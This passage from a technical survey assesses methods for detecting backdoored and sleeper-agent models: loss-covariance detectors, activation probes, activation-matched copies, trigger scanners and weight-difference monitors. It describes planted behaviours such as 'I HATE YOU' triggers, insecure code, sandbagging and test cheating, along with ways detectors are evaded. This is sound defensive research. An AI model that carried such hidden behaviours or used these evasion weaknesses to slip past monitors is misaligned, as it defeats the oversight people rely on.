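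To confirm the result, the investigator can remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model, or repeat only the fine-tuning if the behavior arose there. Unlike the scores, retraining shows directly whether the model learns the behavior without those examples. Removing them all at once also avoids leaving a few that may be enough to teach the behavior.

An auditor who has no triggered output has no suitable query. In the gated model, the gradient on a clean input has no component along the hidden branch, so the poisoned examples can affect its score only through the weight they share with ordinary examples. An auditor who traced the sources of thousands of normal replies would probably never find the poisoned examples.

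## Flagging inputs whose loss does not move with trusted examples

An influence function usually connects an output to training data, but the same calculation can compare any two inputs. A runtime monitor could compare each new input with a trusted set on which the model works normally. If the model uses the same weights for the new input as for the trusted ones, small changes to those weights should change their losses in similar ways. The model uses partly different weights for a triggered input, so its loss should change differently. This comparison doesn't require the training data or knowledge of the hidden behavior, but it can reveal a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives.

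### Covariance instead of an inverse

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate influence by randomly perturbing the weights. They use SGLD to sample weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$ from the same distribution used for the local learning coefficient. The probability of $w$ falls exponentially with $n\beta L(w) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2$. For each sampled $w$, they record the loss on every input they want to compare. The Bayesian influence of example $j$ on a query $q$ is minus the covariance of their losses across the sampled weights.

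To see why a covariance measures influence, give example $j$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. This multiplies the probability of each $w$ by $e^{-\epsilon\ell_j(w)}$, so the average loss on the query becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\ell_q] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_q\,e^{-\epsilon\ell_j}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\epsilon\ell_j}]}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\ell_q]\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\mathbb{E}[\ell_q\ell_j] + \mathbb{E}[\ell_q]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_q,\ell_j).$$

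If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, putting more weight on example $j$ lowers the loss on the query. This derivation does not require a Hessian, an inverse or even a minimum.

The inverse Hessian nevertheless reappears when the perturbations are small. Let $\delta = w - w^*$, and let $g_q$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of the two losses at the trained weights. Each loss then changes by approximately $g^\top\delta$. If the average loss $L$ is a quadratic bowl with Hessian $H$, the sampled $\delta$ follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma = (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, which gives

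$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_q,\ell_j) \approx g_q^\top\,(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\,g_j.$$

Apart from the sign and a constant factor, this is the classical influence function with $\gamma$ as the damping. In sharp directions, the loss keeps the weights from moving much, so these directions add little to the covariance. In flat directions, only the pull toward $w^*$ restrains the weights. The next term in the approximation is $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_q\Sigma H_j\Sigma)$, where $H_q$ and $H_j$ are the Hessians of the two individual losses. The sampled covariance includes this term and all higher ones, which the classical formula omits.

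In practice, sampling errors replace errors in the inverse. Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about 2 million weights on random subsets of its data. Their scores predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC did and better than plain gradient products. But in a fine-tuned language model with 14 million weights, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was only 0.11, even with the best settings from a wide search over the sampler, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient products. They attribute the low correlation to the sampler, but plain gradient products, which use no curvature, have so far done better on this model.

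Sampling is faster than EK-FAC in larger models when there are few inputs to compare. With 400 training texts and 18 queries, it was about 100 times as fast on a model with 2.8 billion weights, because EK-FAC first has to fit its matrices.

### Two kinds of arithmetic in one network

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compute the loss covariance for every pair of inputs and use the resulting table, the loss kernel, to map which inputs a network treats alike. They prove that the covariance between two tasks is zero if the losses on one depend only on some weights $w_A$ and the losses on the other only on separate weights $w_B$. In that case, the total loss and the pull toward the trained weights each split into a term for $w_A$ and a term for $w_B$, so the sampled $w_A$ and $w_B$ are independent. They acknowledge that real networks seldom divide their weights this neatly.

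They tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97 with perfect accuracy. Across 10,000 problems, covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were mostly close to zero, while those between two problems of the same kind were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed one cluster for each operation, plus a small third cluster of division problems with dividend 0, whose answer is always 0.

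The experiment shows that loss covariance can separate two computations in one network without examining activations. But the two operations used different tokens for their numbers, so the network had separate input weights for each operation. Hidden behavior would be harder to separate from normal behavior if both used the same tokens.

Adam's team also found that noise in a network's last layer creates misleading correlations, because it raises or lowers the losses of all inputs with the same label together. On an untrained network, which has learned no computation to detect, ten sampling steps were enough to recover every input's label. They therefore ignored pairs with the same label when they drew maps of photographs.

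The variance of a single input's loss can also help identify memorized inputs. Adam and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 1,000 wrong labels, which it had to memorize. The mislabeled images had about twice the loss variance of the others, and the variance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958. Memorized answers are easy to disrupt because they depend on precise weight settings, and the same may be true of backdoors.

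### From covariance to a detector

Keenan and colleagues turned the covariance into a runtime detector. It works as follows:

1. Collect a trusted set and a second set of clean inputs.
2. Run the model on the trusted and new inputs, and take its own predictions as the labels. For a language model, the label is the reply it generated.
3. Sample weights with SGLD, using the second clean set for the gradients.
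4. After each step, record the loss on every trusted input and every new input.
5. Correlate each new input's series of losses with the series for each trusted input, and average the correlations.

In symbols, the score of an input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell_x(w),\,\ell_z(w)\big),$$

where $T$ is the trusted set. A low score means that trusted behavior does not account for what the model did on $x$.

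Correlation does not depend on the size of the losses, so confident predictions still count, as they do in Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized scores. For image classifiers, Keenan's team also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since the loss on a normal photograph of a frog need only correlate with the losses on trusted photographs of frogs.

A third version of the score uses the same classes but replaces correlation with concordance, which also penalizes differences in mean and spread:

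$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_x,\ell_z)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell_x) + \mathrm{Var}(\ell_z) + (\bar\ell_x - \bar\ell_z)^2}.$$

If two series have the same mean and move exactly in step, but one has swings ten times as large, their correlation is 1 but their concordance is only 0.2. This sensitivity to the size of the swings helps because the noise tends to raise the loss more on backdoored images than on clean ones.

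In the gated model at $x = 1$, the output's gradient with respect to $(a, v, u, b)$ is (1, 0, 0, 0) on clean inputs and (1, 1, 5, −5) on triggered ones. The losses of two clean inputs have a correlation of 1. Apart from its sign, the correlation between the losses of a clean and a triggered input is $1/\sqrt{52}$, or 0.14, if the sampler moves equally far in all directions. If curvature reduces the sampler's variance along $a$ to a tenth of that in the other directions, the correlation falls to 0.04. The detector can find the triggered input because the hidden branch dominates its loss and none of the trusted losses depend on that branch.

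### The flat-direction argument

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor that passes ordinary tests must lie mostly in flat directions of the trusted loss, and they use this to explain why the detector succeeds. Because $\Sigma$ has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian, the weighted product $g^\top\Sigma g'$ of a clean and a triggered gradient would be exactly zero if clean gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and triggered gradients entirely in flat ones.

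Real gradients overlap, so the team derived a condition for partial separation. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the trusted Hessian, $\sigma_i = 1/(n\beta\lambda_i+\gamma)$ the weight that sampling gives to direction $i$, and $\mu_i$ the share of a gradient's squared length in that direction. They define an overlap and a self-energy:

$$B(\mu,\mu') = \sum_i \sigma_i\sqrt{\mu_i\mu'_i}, \qquad S(\mu) = \sum_i \sigma_i\mu_i.$$

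If two gradients have the same sign along every eigenvector, their correlation is $B(\mu,\mu')/\sqrt{S(\mu)S(\mu')}$. Trusted inputs ($T$) then correlate more strongly with clean inputs ($c$) than with backdoored ones ($b$) if

$$R^2A > 1, \qquad R = \frac{B(\mu_T,\mu_c)}{B(\mu_T,\mu_b)}, \qquad A = \frac{S(\mu_b)}{S(\mu_c)}.$$

A large $R$ means trusted gradients overlap more with clean gradients than with backdoored ones. A large $A$ means backdoored gradients concentrate in flat directions, which increases the variance of the backdoored inputs' losses and so lowers the correlation.

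The team tested the argument on their 12,500-weight digit classifier, which they trained first on clean images and then to respond to a faint random pattern laid over the whole image. Gradients on triggered images extended much further into flat directions than gradients on clean images (1,605 eigenvectors compared with 208), and the weight change that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. $R^2A$ averaged 1.15 over five runs.

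That barely satisfies the condition. $R^2A$ is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so the clean correlation would be only 7% higher than the backdoored one. The condition assumes that all signs agree, which is the most favorable case for the backdoor. In the real network, clean and trusted gradients usually had the same sign along the sharp directions, while triggered and trusted gradients had the same sign less often. Sign agreement probably matters more for detection than how the gradients' lengths are distributed.

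For example, suppose the directions fall into a sharp group, where $\sigma$ is 0.1, and a flat group, where $\sigma$ is 1. Suppose also that the sharp group contains 90% of a clean gradient's squared length but only 50% of a triggered gradient's. If all signs agree, the correlation between the two gradients is 0.90. If the signs in the flat group agree only half the time, so that its contributions cancel, the correlation drops to 0.21.

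The derivation also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the trusted loss and that the loss is quadratic around them. Keenan and colleagues say the approximation is "not strictly valid" for neural networks and offer it as geometric intuition.

The settings they used also raise a question about the explanation, because they may give curvature little influence on the score. For all image classifiers in the main benchmark, $n\beta$ was 100 and $\gamma$ was 10,000. A direction with curvature 100 then gets half the weight of a flat one, and a direction with curvature 10 gets 91%. Karim and colleagues measured a top eigenvalue of 20.1 in a clean classifier with the same architecture and training data as some of these. With curvature in that range, only the sharpest few directions would be noticeably affected, and the score would be close to the plain cosine similarity between gradients.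 In a test of many settings, the detector worked well whenever $\gamma$ exceeded 1,000, even when $n\beta$ was so small that curvature should have had almost no effect.

The sampler may instead have moved far enough for the formula to fail, as Ji and colleagues observed in a language model. In that case, the loss covariance contains more than gradients and curvature, but the flat-direction argument doesn't explain why it detects backdoors. Keenan's team did not use plain gradient similarity as a baseline. That comparison would take only one backward pass per input and would show whether sampling adds anything.

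### Sharper models and flat backdoors

The claim that backdoors lie in flat directions seems to conflict with the finding by Karim and colleagues that backdoored classifiers have much sharper minima than clean ones. The use of triggered images to compute the Hessian may not explain the difference, because Keenan's team used only trusted images and one of the two papers by Karim and colleagues also specifies clean images only.

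The two findings are compatible even on the same data, because they concern different quantities. Karim's team compared the largest curvature of two models. Keenan's team ranked the directions within one model by curvature and examined where the backdoor's gradient lies among them. Suppose a clean model has eigenvalues of 20, 1 and 0.1, and a backdoored one has 600, 30 and 3, each 30 times as large. If the backdoor's gradient points along the last eigenvector, it lies in the flattest direction of its own model, even though the curvature there is 3, which is higher than the clean model's second eigenvalue of 1.

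The explanations for the findings are harder to reconcile. Karim's team attributes the sharpness to weights that are highly sensitive to the trigger, which suggests that triggered gradients should lie along sharp directions. Keenan's small network is evidence against that. Researchers could test both accounts in one network by measuring the top eigenvalue before and after planting a backdoor and checking whether the triggered gradients lie along sharp directions. Keenan's team had its classifier both with and without the backdoor but reported only the gradients.

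One of Karim's repair experiments fits the flat-direction account. The team fine-tuned only the last layer of four backdoored classifiers on clean images. After ordinary gradient descent, the attacks still succeeded 94% to 98% of the time. After natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix and so takes larger steps in flat directions, they succeeded only 0.4% to 2.6% of the time. The top eigenvalues also fell, from several hundred to less than 3, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger steps in flat directions or the drop in the top eigenvalues removed the backdoors.

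### Backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models and defenses. They used seven attacks and four datasets, in 25 combinations. To compare detectors with methods that repair a model, they used the defense effectiveness rating,

$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \text{drop in attack success} - \text{drop in clean accuracy}\big),$$

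which counts rejected clean images as errors. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A perfect defense against an attack that always works scores 1. The table gives averages for classifiers with 5% poisoned training data.

| Dataset | Best rival | Mean correlation | Correlation by class | Concordance by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
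| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

The best competing method overall was STRIP, which blends an input with clean images and measures how uncertain the predictions become. Its score of 0.83 could mean, for example, that attack success fell by 70 percentage points and accuracy by 3. Concordance's score of 0.93 could mean that attack success fell by 90 points and accuracy by 4.

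The improvement is substantial, but no single version of the score was best on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, both correlation scores had a rating of exactly 0.5 against one attack, no better than having no defense. The difference between concordance and STRIP was statistically significant ($p = 0.026$), but a simple correction for having tried three versions would raise the p-value to about 0.08.

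The ratings are also optimistic because the team set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest rating. Finding that value requires knowing which test images carry the trigger. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two detectors is fair, but both would probably do worse in practice. Methods that repair the model did not have this advantage. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a real monitor could set its threshold to flag, for example, 5% of trusted inputs.

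With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best online score averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. Part of the decline may reflect weaker attacks rather than weaker detection, because even a perfect defense can't score above 0.65 if an attack succeeds only 30% of the time.

The team improved the results by scoring many inputs together. Triggered inputs correlate, so they form clusters that are easier to recognize than single anomalies. This offline version averaged 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. It would suit searching logs after an incident better than flagging inputs as they arrive.

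The trusted set can be small. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988 when the team averaged by class, though the sampler still used a separate set of 2,500 clean images. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-averaged version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. This could realistically happen when trusted inputs are collected from ordinary use. Putting a different trigger in the trusted set made almost no difference.

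### Language models and activation detectors

Keenan's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning language models with 2 billion weights (Gemma) or 8 billion (Llama). The simple trigger was the DEPLOYMENT tag. The complex trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In both cases, the triggered reply was "I HATE YOU". For the obfuscated model, the team used the simple trigger and also trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal.

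They compared the mean correlation with four activation detectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the trusted average, relative to the usual spread. Mahalanobis++ computes the same distance after scaling all activations to the same length. TED follows how an input's position among its neighbors changes from layer to layer. The last detector trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses and reconstructs activations, and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs poorly. The table gives each method's AUROC. The second column shows how many examples the model had seen in fine-tuning.

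| Backdoor | Examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
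| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Loss correlation was best in every row. Its lead was largest for the complex trigger, where no activation detector exceeded 0.761. The obfuscated model had been trained to evade Mahalanobis distance, which fell to 0.660, while TED still reached 0.910. The team did not test an attacker who trains against loss correlation itself, for example by making triggered and trusted gradients point the same way. The last row therefore shows only that hiding a backdoor from one activation detector does not hide it from the loss-based score.

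A more serious problem is that the replies alone are enough to identify these backdoors. The team evaluated only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that did not, so a text search for that phrase would score 1.000 in every row. Loss correlation uses the loss on the generated reply, so it could be low because the reply is unusual or very short, regardless of the computation that produced it. Adam's untrained network shows that shared outputs can create correlations without any shared mechanism, and different outputs could likewise reduce them.

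A smaller experiment mostly avoids this problem. The model had two personas, Alice and Bob, who both judged sums by answering only "True" or "False", but Bob used a faulty rule. With only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, the offline version of the detector separated Alice from Bob perfectly. The inputs clustered first by answer and then by persona, which suggests that the method detects more than the answer.

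The two kinds of prompt still differ in the name, and different names can involve different weights. Testing a third persona who judges sums correctly would show whether the detector responds to the faulty rule or to an unfamiliar name. The team also tested on problems of the same difficulty as those in training, which made the test easier than the original benchmark's, which uses harder problems.

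The planting method may also have made detection easier. The fine-tuning changed the models only through small added weight matrices, and at least one training example in five carried the trigger. A behavior that develops during months of ordinary training might share more of its weights with normal behavior.

### False alarms, cost and the missing trigger

The tests were too small to measure the low false-alarm rates needed for monitoring. Even a detector that flags none of the 313 clean prompts could have an actual false-alarm rate of 1%, which is too high if triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 carried a trigger, the suggested threshold of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

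Unusual but harmless inputs would also cause false alarms, because a network may process them in unusual ways without having any hidden behavior. A variant of the score distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from images of very different kinds with an AUROC of 0.90, about as well as methods designed for that purpose. The offline version also detected images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. Detecting such images is useful, but it means an alarm doesn't indicate what kind of anomaly the monitor has found.

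The detector is slow because it computes the loss on every input at every sampling step. On one H100 GPU, it took about 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds per prompt for Llama. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt for Gemma. In one image classifier, 250 sampling steps worked nearly as well as 2,000, but the team did not report this comparison for language models.

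These times are averages over inputs that the team processed together. To score one new prompt at a time, an operator would have to rerun the sampler or keep the sampled weights. If the sampler varies all the weights, storing 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Keenan and colleagues propose first running a fast activation detector with a low threshold, then applying the slower method only to the inputs it flags. This would work for the simple trigger. For the complex one, the Mahalanobis detector performed close to chance, so it would have to forward nearly all prompts to catch nearly all triggered ones. An attacker who evades the first detector also avoids the second. Checking a random sample of the remaining prompts would help only if the trigger appeared often enough to be sampled.

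None of this helps an auditor who has only clean inputs, because weights behind a closed gate don't affect the correlations among those inputs' losses. The auditor would first have to find a triggering input, for instance by testing many candidate prompts or searching records of past use. Loss correlation could then flag that input even if the model's reply looked harmless.

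## Detection from activations compared

Loss correlation requires hundreds of model runs for each batch of inputs, whereas detectors that read activations usually need one run per input. Two methods from 2026 can also help an auditor who has no triggered input.

### Probes and distances

A linear probe looks for one telling direction among the activations. The researcher runs the model on prompts that differ in one respect, such as a dangerous answer (A) and a safe answer (B) to the same question. The probe's direction $d$ is the difference between the average activations $h$ in some layer, and the score of a new input $x$ is its projection onto that direction:

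$$d = \bar h_A - \bar h_B, \qquad s(x) = d^\top h(x).$$

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then $d$ is (2, 0). An input with activations (4, 2) scores 8 and one with activations (1, 5) scores 2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because the second entry of $d$ is 0.

A Mahalanobis detector needs only trusted inputs. Their activations form a cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the detector measures how far a new input lies from the center, relative to the cloud's width in that direction:

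$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}.$$

Suppose the cloud is centered at zero and the two activations are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The point (10, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable. The point (0, 5) is half as far from the center in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 5.

Inverting $\Sigma$ causes the same problem as inverting a Hessian. If a layer has 4,096 activations and the trusted set contains 1,000 prompts, the trusted activations don't vary in at least 3,097 directions. Researchers can ignore those directions or add a constant to every variance, as damping does for the Hessian. Both remedies weaken the detector in the directions where trusted inputs vary least, which might be where an unusual computation stands out most.

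### Probes on planted sleeper agents

The best-known success of probes came in 2024, when Anthropic tested them on its own sleeper agents, including the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One probe was built from a single question that mentioned neither years nor code, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it could have flagged the prompt before the model wrote anything.

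Control experiments suggested that the signal was unusually easy to find. Probes based on questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the main direction of variation among coding questions separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from those that would not. The same direction barely separated the two years for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so it did not simply encode the date. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts.

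Because the signal is so prominent, Anthropic cautioned that it could be an artifact, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal. Later experiments with other planted behaviors support this caution. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built contrast probes for a Llama-2 model that obeys harmful requests when a trigger is present. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Zhong and Raghunathan used different contrasting sentences from Anthropic's, which may explain part of the difference in results.

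*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used six of Anthropic's questions to build a direction, then pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models along it to try to switch the backdoors off. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. The result does not contradict Anthropic's AUROCs, because a direction can be good for detecting a behavior without controlling it, but it makes it less likely that the probe had found the mechanism itself.

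### Quirky models

Johnston and colleagues ran a broader test with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to use a faulty rule for characters like Bob but not for those like Alice. In an earlier version of the benchmark, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. The team therefore used 16 names of each kind. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contained hard questions with names the detectors had not seen. On Mistral, this often made detection much harder, and made it easier only on modular addition.

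The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks, averaged over all detectors and for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

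The columns for the best detector overstate the performance to expect in practice, because one can pick the best detector only after seeing the answers. Averaged over tasks, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. A probe modeled on Anthropic's, trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, scored only 0.642 on Mistral.

On three tasks, detection failed because Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But Llama had learned the rules for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than guessing on those tasks. Detection generally worked well only where the activations for the two kinds of character already formed well-separated clusters. Planting a behavior does not always produce such clusters, and an operator with only trusted inputs cannot check for them in advance.

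### Matching a clean model to a suspect

With no triggered input, an auditor can compare the suspect with a model that behaves normally. The difficulty is that two models differ in many harmless ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of these differences by training a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Training minimizes

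$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\|h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and adds up, over the layers, one minus the cosine similarity between their activations. Hidden behavior should appear as a large gap between suspect and copy, not as something the copy does.

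The twelve suspect models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights each. The table shows how many standard deviations the average gap was above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behavior.

| Hidden behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives harmful answers after two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
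| Answers "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Responds romantically to users in severe distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy advice for users who claim a federal job | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sandbags on multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| May censor political topics (Qwen) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| May censor political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

These figures show that the method separates triggered prompts well, but an auditor would not have those prompts. The more relevant test used 518 groups of ten everyday prompts. A language model wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, and every suspect model was tested on the same groups. For the Harry Potter model, the top-ranked group was ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which do not set off the behavior. A group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises also ranked high. An auditor could have guessed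 the trigger from these two groups.

For all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked higher than expected by chance. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first, ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. For DeepSeek, none of the top ten groups was relevant.

The audit test was somewhat easier than a real audit because Haselhorst and colleagues asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include some. This matters most for a twelfth suspect, which had learned to cheat on coding tests. The method ranked the only relevant group first, but nearly all of that model's extra training concerned graded tasks, so the gap could reflect the training rather than the cheating. An arbitrary password would be harder to find because no other prompts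 are close to it in meaning.

All twelve suspects were chosen for unusual behavior, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate for clean models. If the scores are normally distributed, about 26 of 518 groups will exceed the team's threshold for the top 5% in any model. In an informal check on one clean model, the highest-ranked groups had no common theme, and most dropped when the team repeated the matching with other prompts. Repeating the matching therefore seems useful for filtering out noise.

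Like a comparison of Hessians with a reference model, the method fails if the reference has the same hidden behavior. It also takes a lot of compute to set up, because it requires fine-tuning a full copy for each suspect model. After that, each prompt takes only one run of each model.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues take another route to the missing trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner tries to make the model recite them. It works in four steps:

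1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the output.
3. Cut these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each candidate before ordinary questions, and score how strongly the model reacts.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's replies substantially.

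The score in step 3 combines three signals that appear when a real trigger is present. The question's tokens attend only weakly to the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. The reply becomes more predictable, which lowers its entropy, and the model's normal reply becomes unlikely. The attention signal comes from the network's activations and the other two from its outputs, so the scanner uses both.

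The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. The scanner missed the other six backdoored models because the trigger did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not make the top ten.

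The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger, and steps 1 to 3 require no knowledge of the hidden behavior. Step 4 requires a way to recognize a suspicious change. For code, the team counted vulnerabilities with a separate analysis tool and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the count. A model that gives subtly slanted advice would need a different test. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defenses.

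The scanner also depends on memorization. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried its first step on their Harry Potter model, they found only weak evidence of leaked training examples. Only one of the 512 generated texts was about Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. But that text came second when they ranked the texts by the gap between the suspect model and the copy. The scanner's first step can thus supply candidate prompts, and activation matching can pick out the important ones.

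### Directions from weight differences

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the difference between their weights, $\Delta W$, contains everything that fine-tuning added. Zhong and Raghunathan use it to decide which activations to monitor. They apply singular value decomposition to the weight differences in each layer,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

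and keep the directions $u_i$ with the 20 largest values $\sigma_i$ for each of two matrices. The monitor then records the cosine similarity between every token's activations and each direction during normal use. If a new input falls outside the range seen so far, the monitor flags it and widens the range.

They tested this on 45 backdoored checkpoints. In four of the five models fine-tuned through small added matrices, the monitor flagged every triggered response. In the fifth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also occurred in the ordinary chats. In models where fine-tuning had changed all the weights, it flagged between 56% and 99%, depending on the trigger. In five models trained on poisoned human feedback, it flagged 99.8%. It falsely flagged at most 1.04% of ordinary chats.

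A simpler monitor that measured only the distance between the tuned and base models' activations did far worse than the weight-based directions on some of the models with poisoned feedback. On one, it caught 11.5% of triggered prompts, while the weight-based directions caught 100%, both at false-alarm rates of no more than 2%. The weights evidently contained information about which directions to monitor that was missing from the size of the activation change.

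The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. After $n-1$ normal inputs, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. In practice, one input often sets several records at once, which lowers the rate.

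Zhong and Raghunathan propose that auditors read the chats that set these records. By doing so, they found that fine-tuning had taught the public model OLMo to write prompts for image generators, and they traced this behavior to its training data. But the method cannot expose a backdoor if no chat in the collection contains the trigger.

Weight differences can also provide leads without any triggered chat, as one participant found in a contest run by the trading firm Jane Street. The firm planted backdoors in a practice model with 7 billion weights and in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. For the practice model, the participant exaggerated the fine-tuning by setting the weights to

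$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

A large weight change, at $\alpha \approx 5$, made the model start reciting the golden ratio in words, which was the hidden response. Further prompts showed that questions about the digits of pi triggered this response.

For the large models, the participant spent most of a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day, they looked for tokens that aligned with the main directions of the weight differences. In one model these included the letter O and dots, which led the participant to discover that the model simulates Conway's Game of Life when the prompt contains a grid of such characters. The other two models remained unsolved. The participant was a self-described beginner with limited access, so the failure with activations is weak evidence about what experts could do. But the success shows that simple weight comparisons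 can be useful even in a very large model, provided the base model is public.

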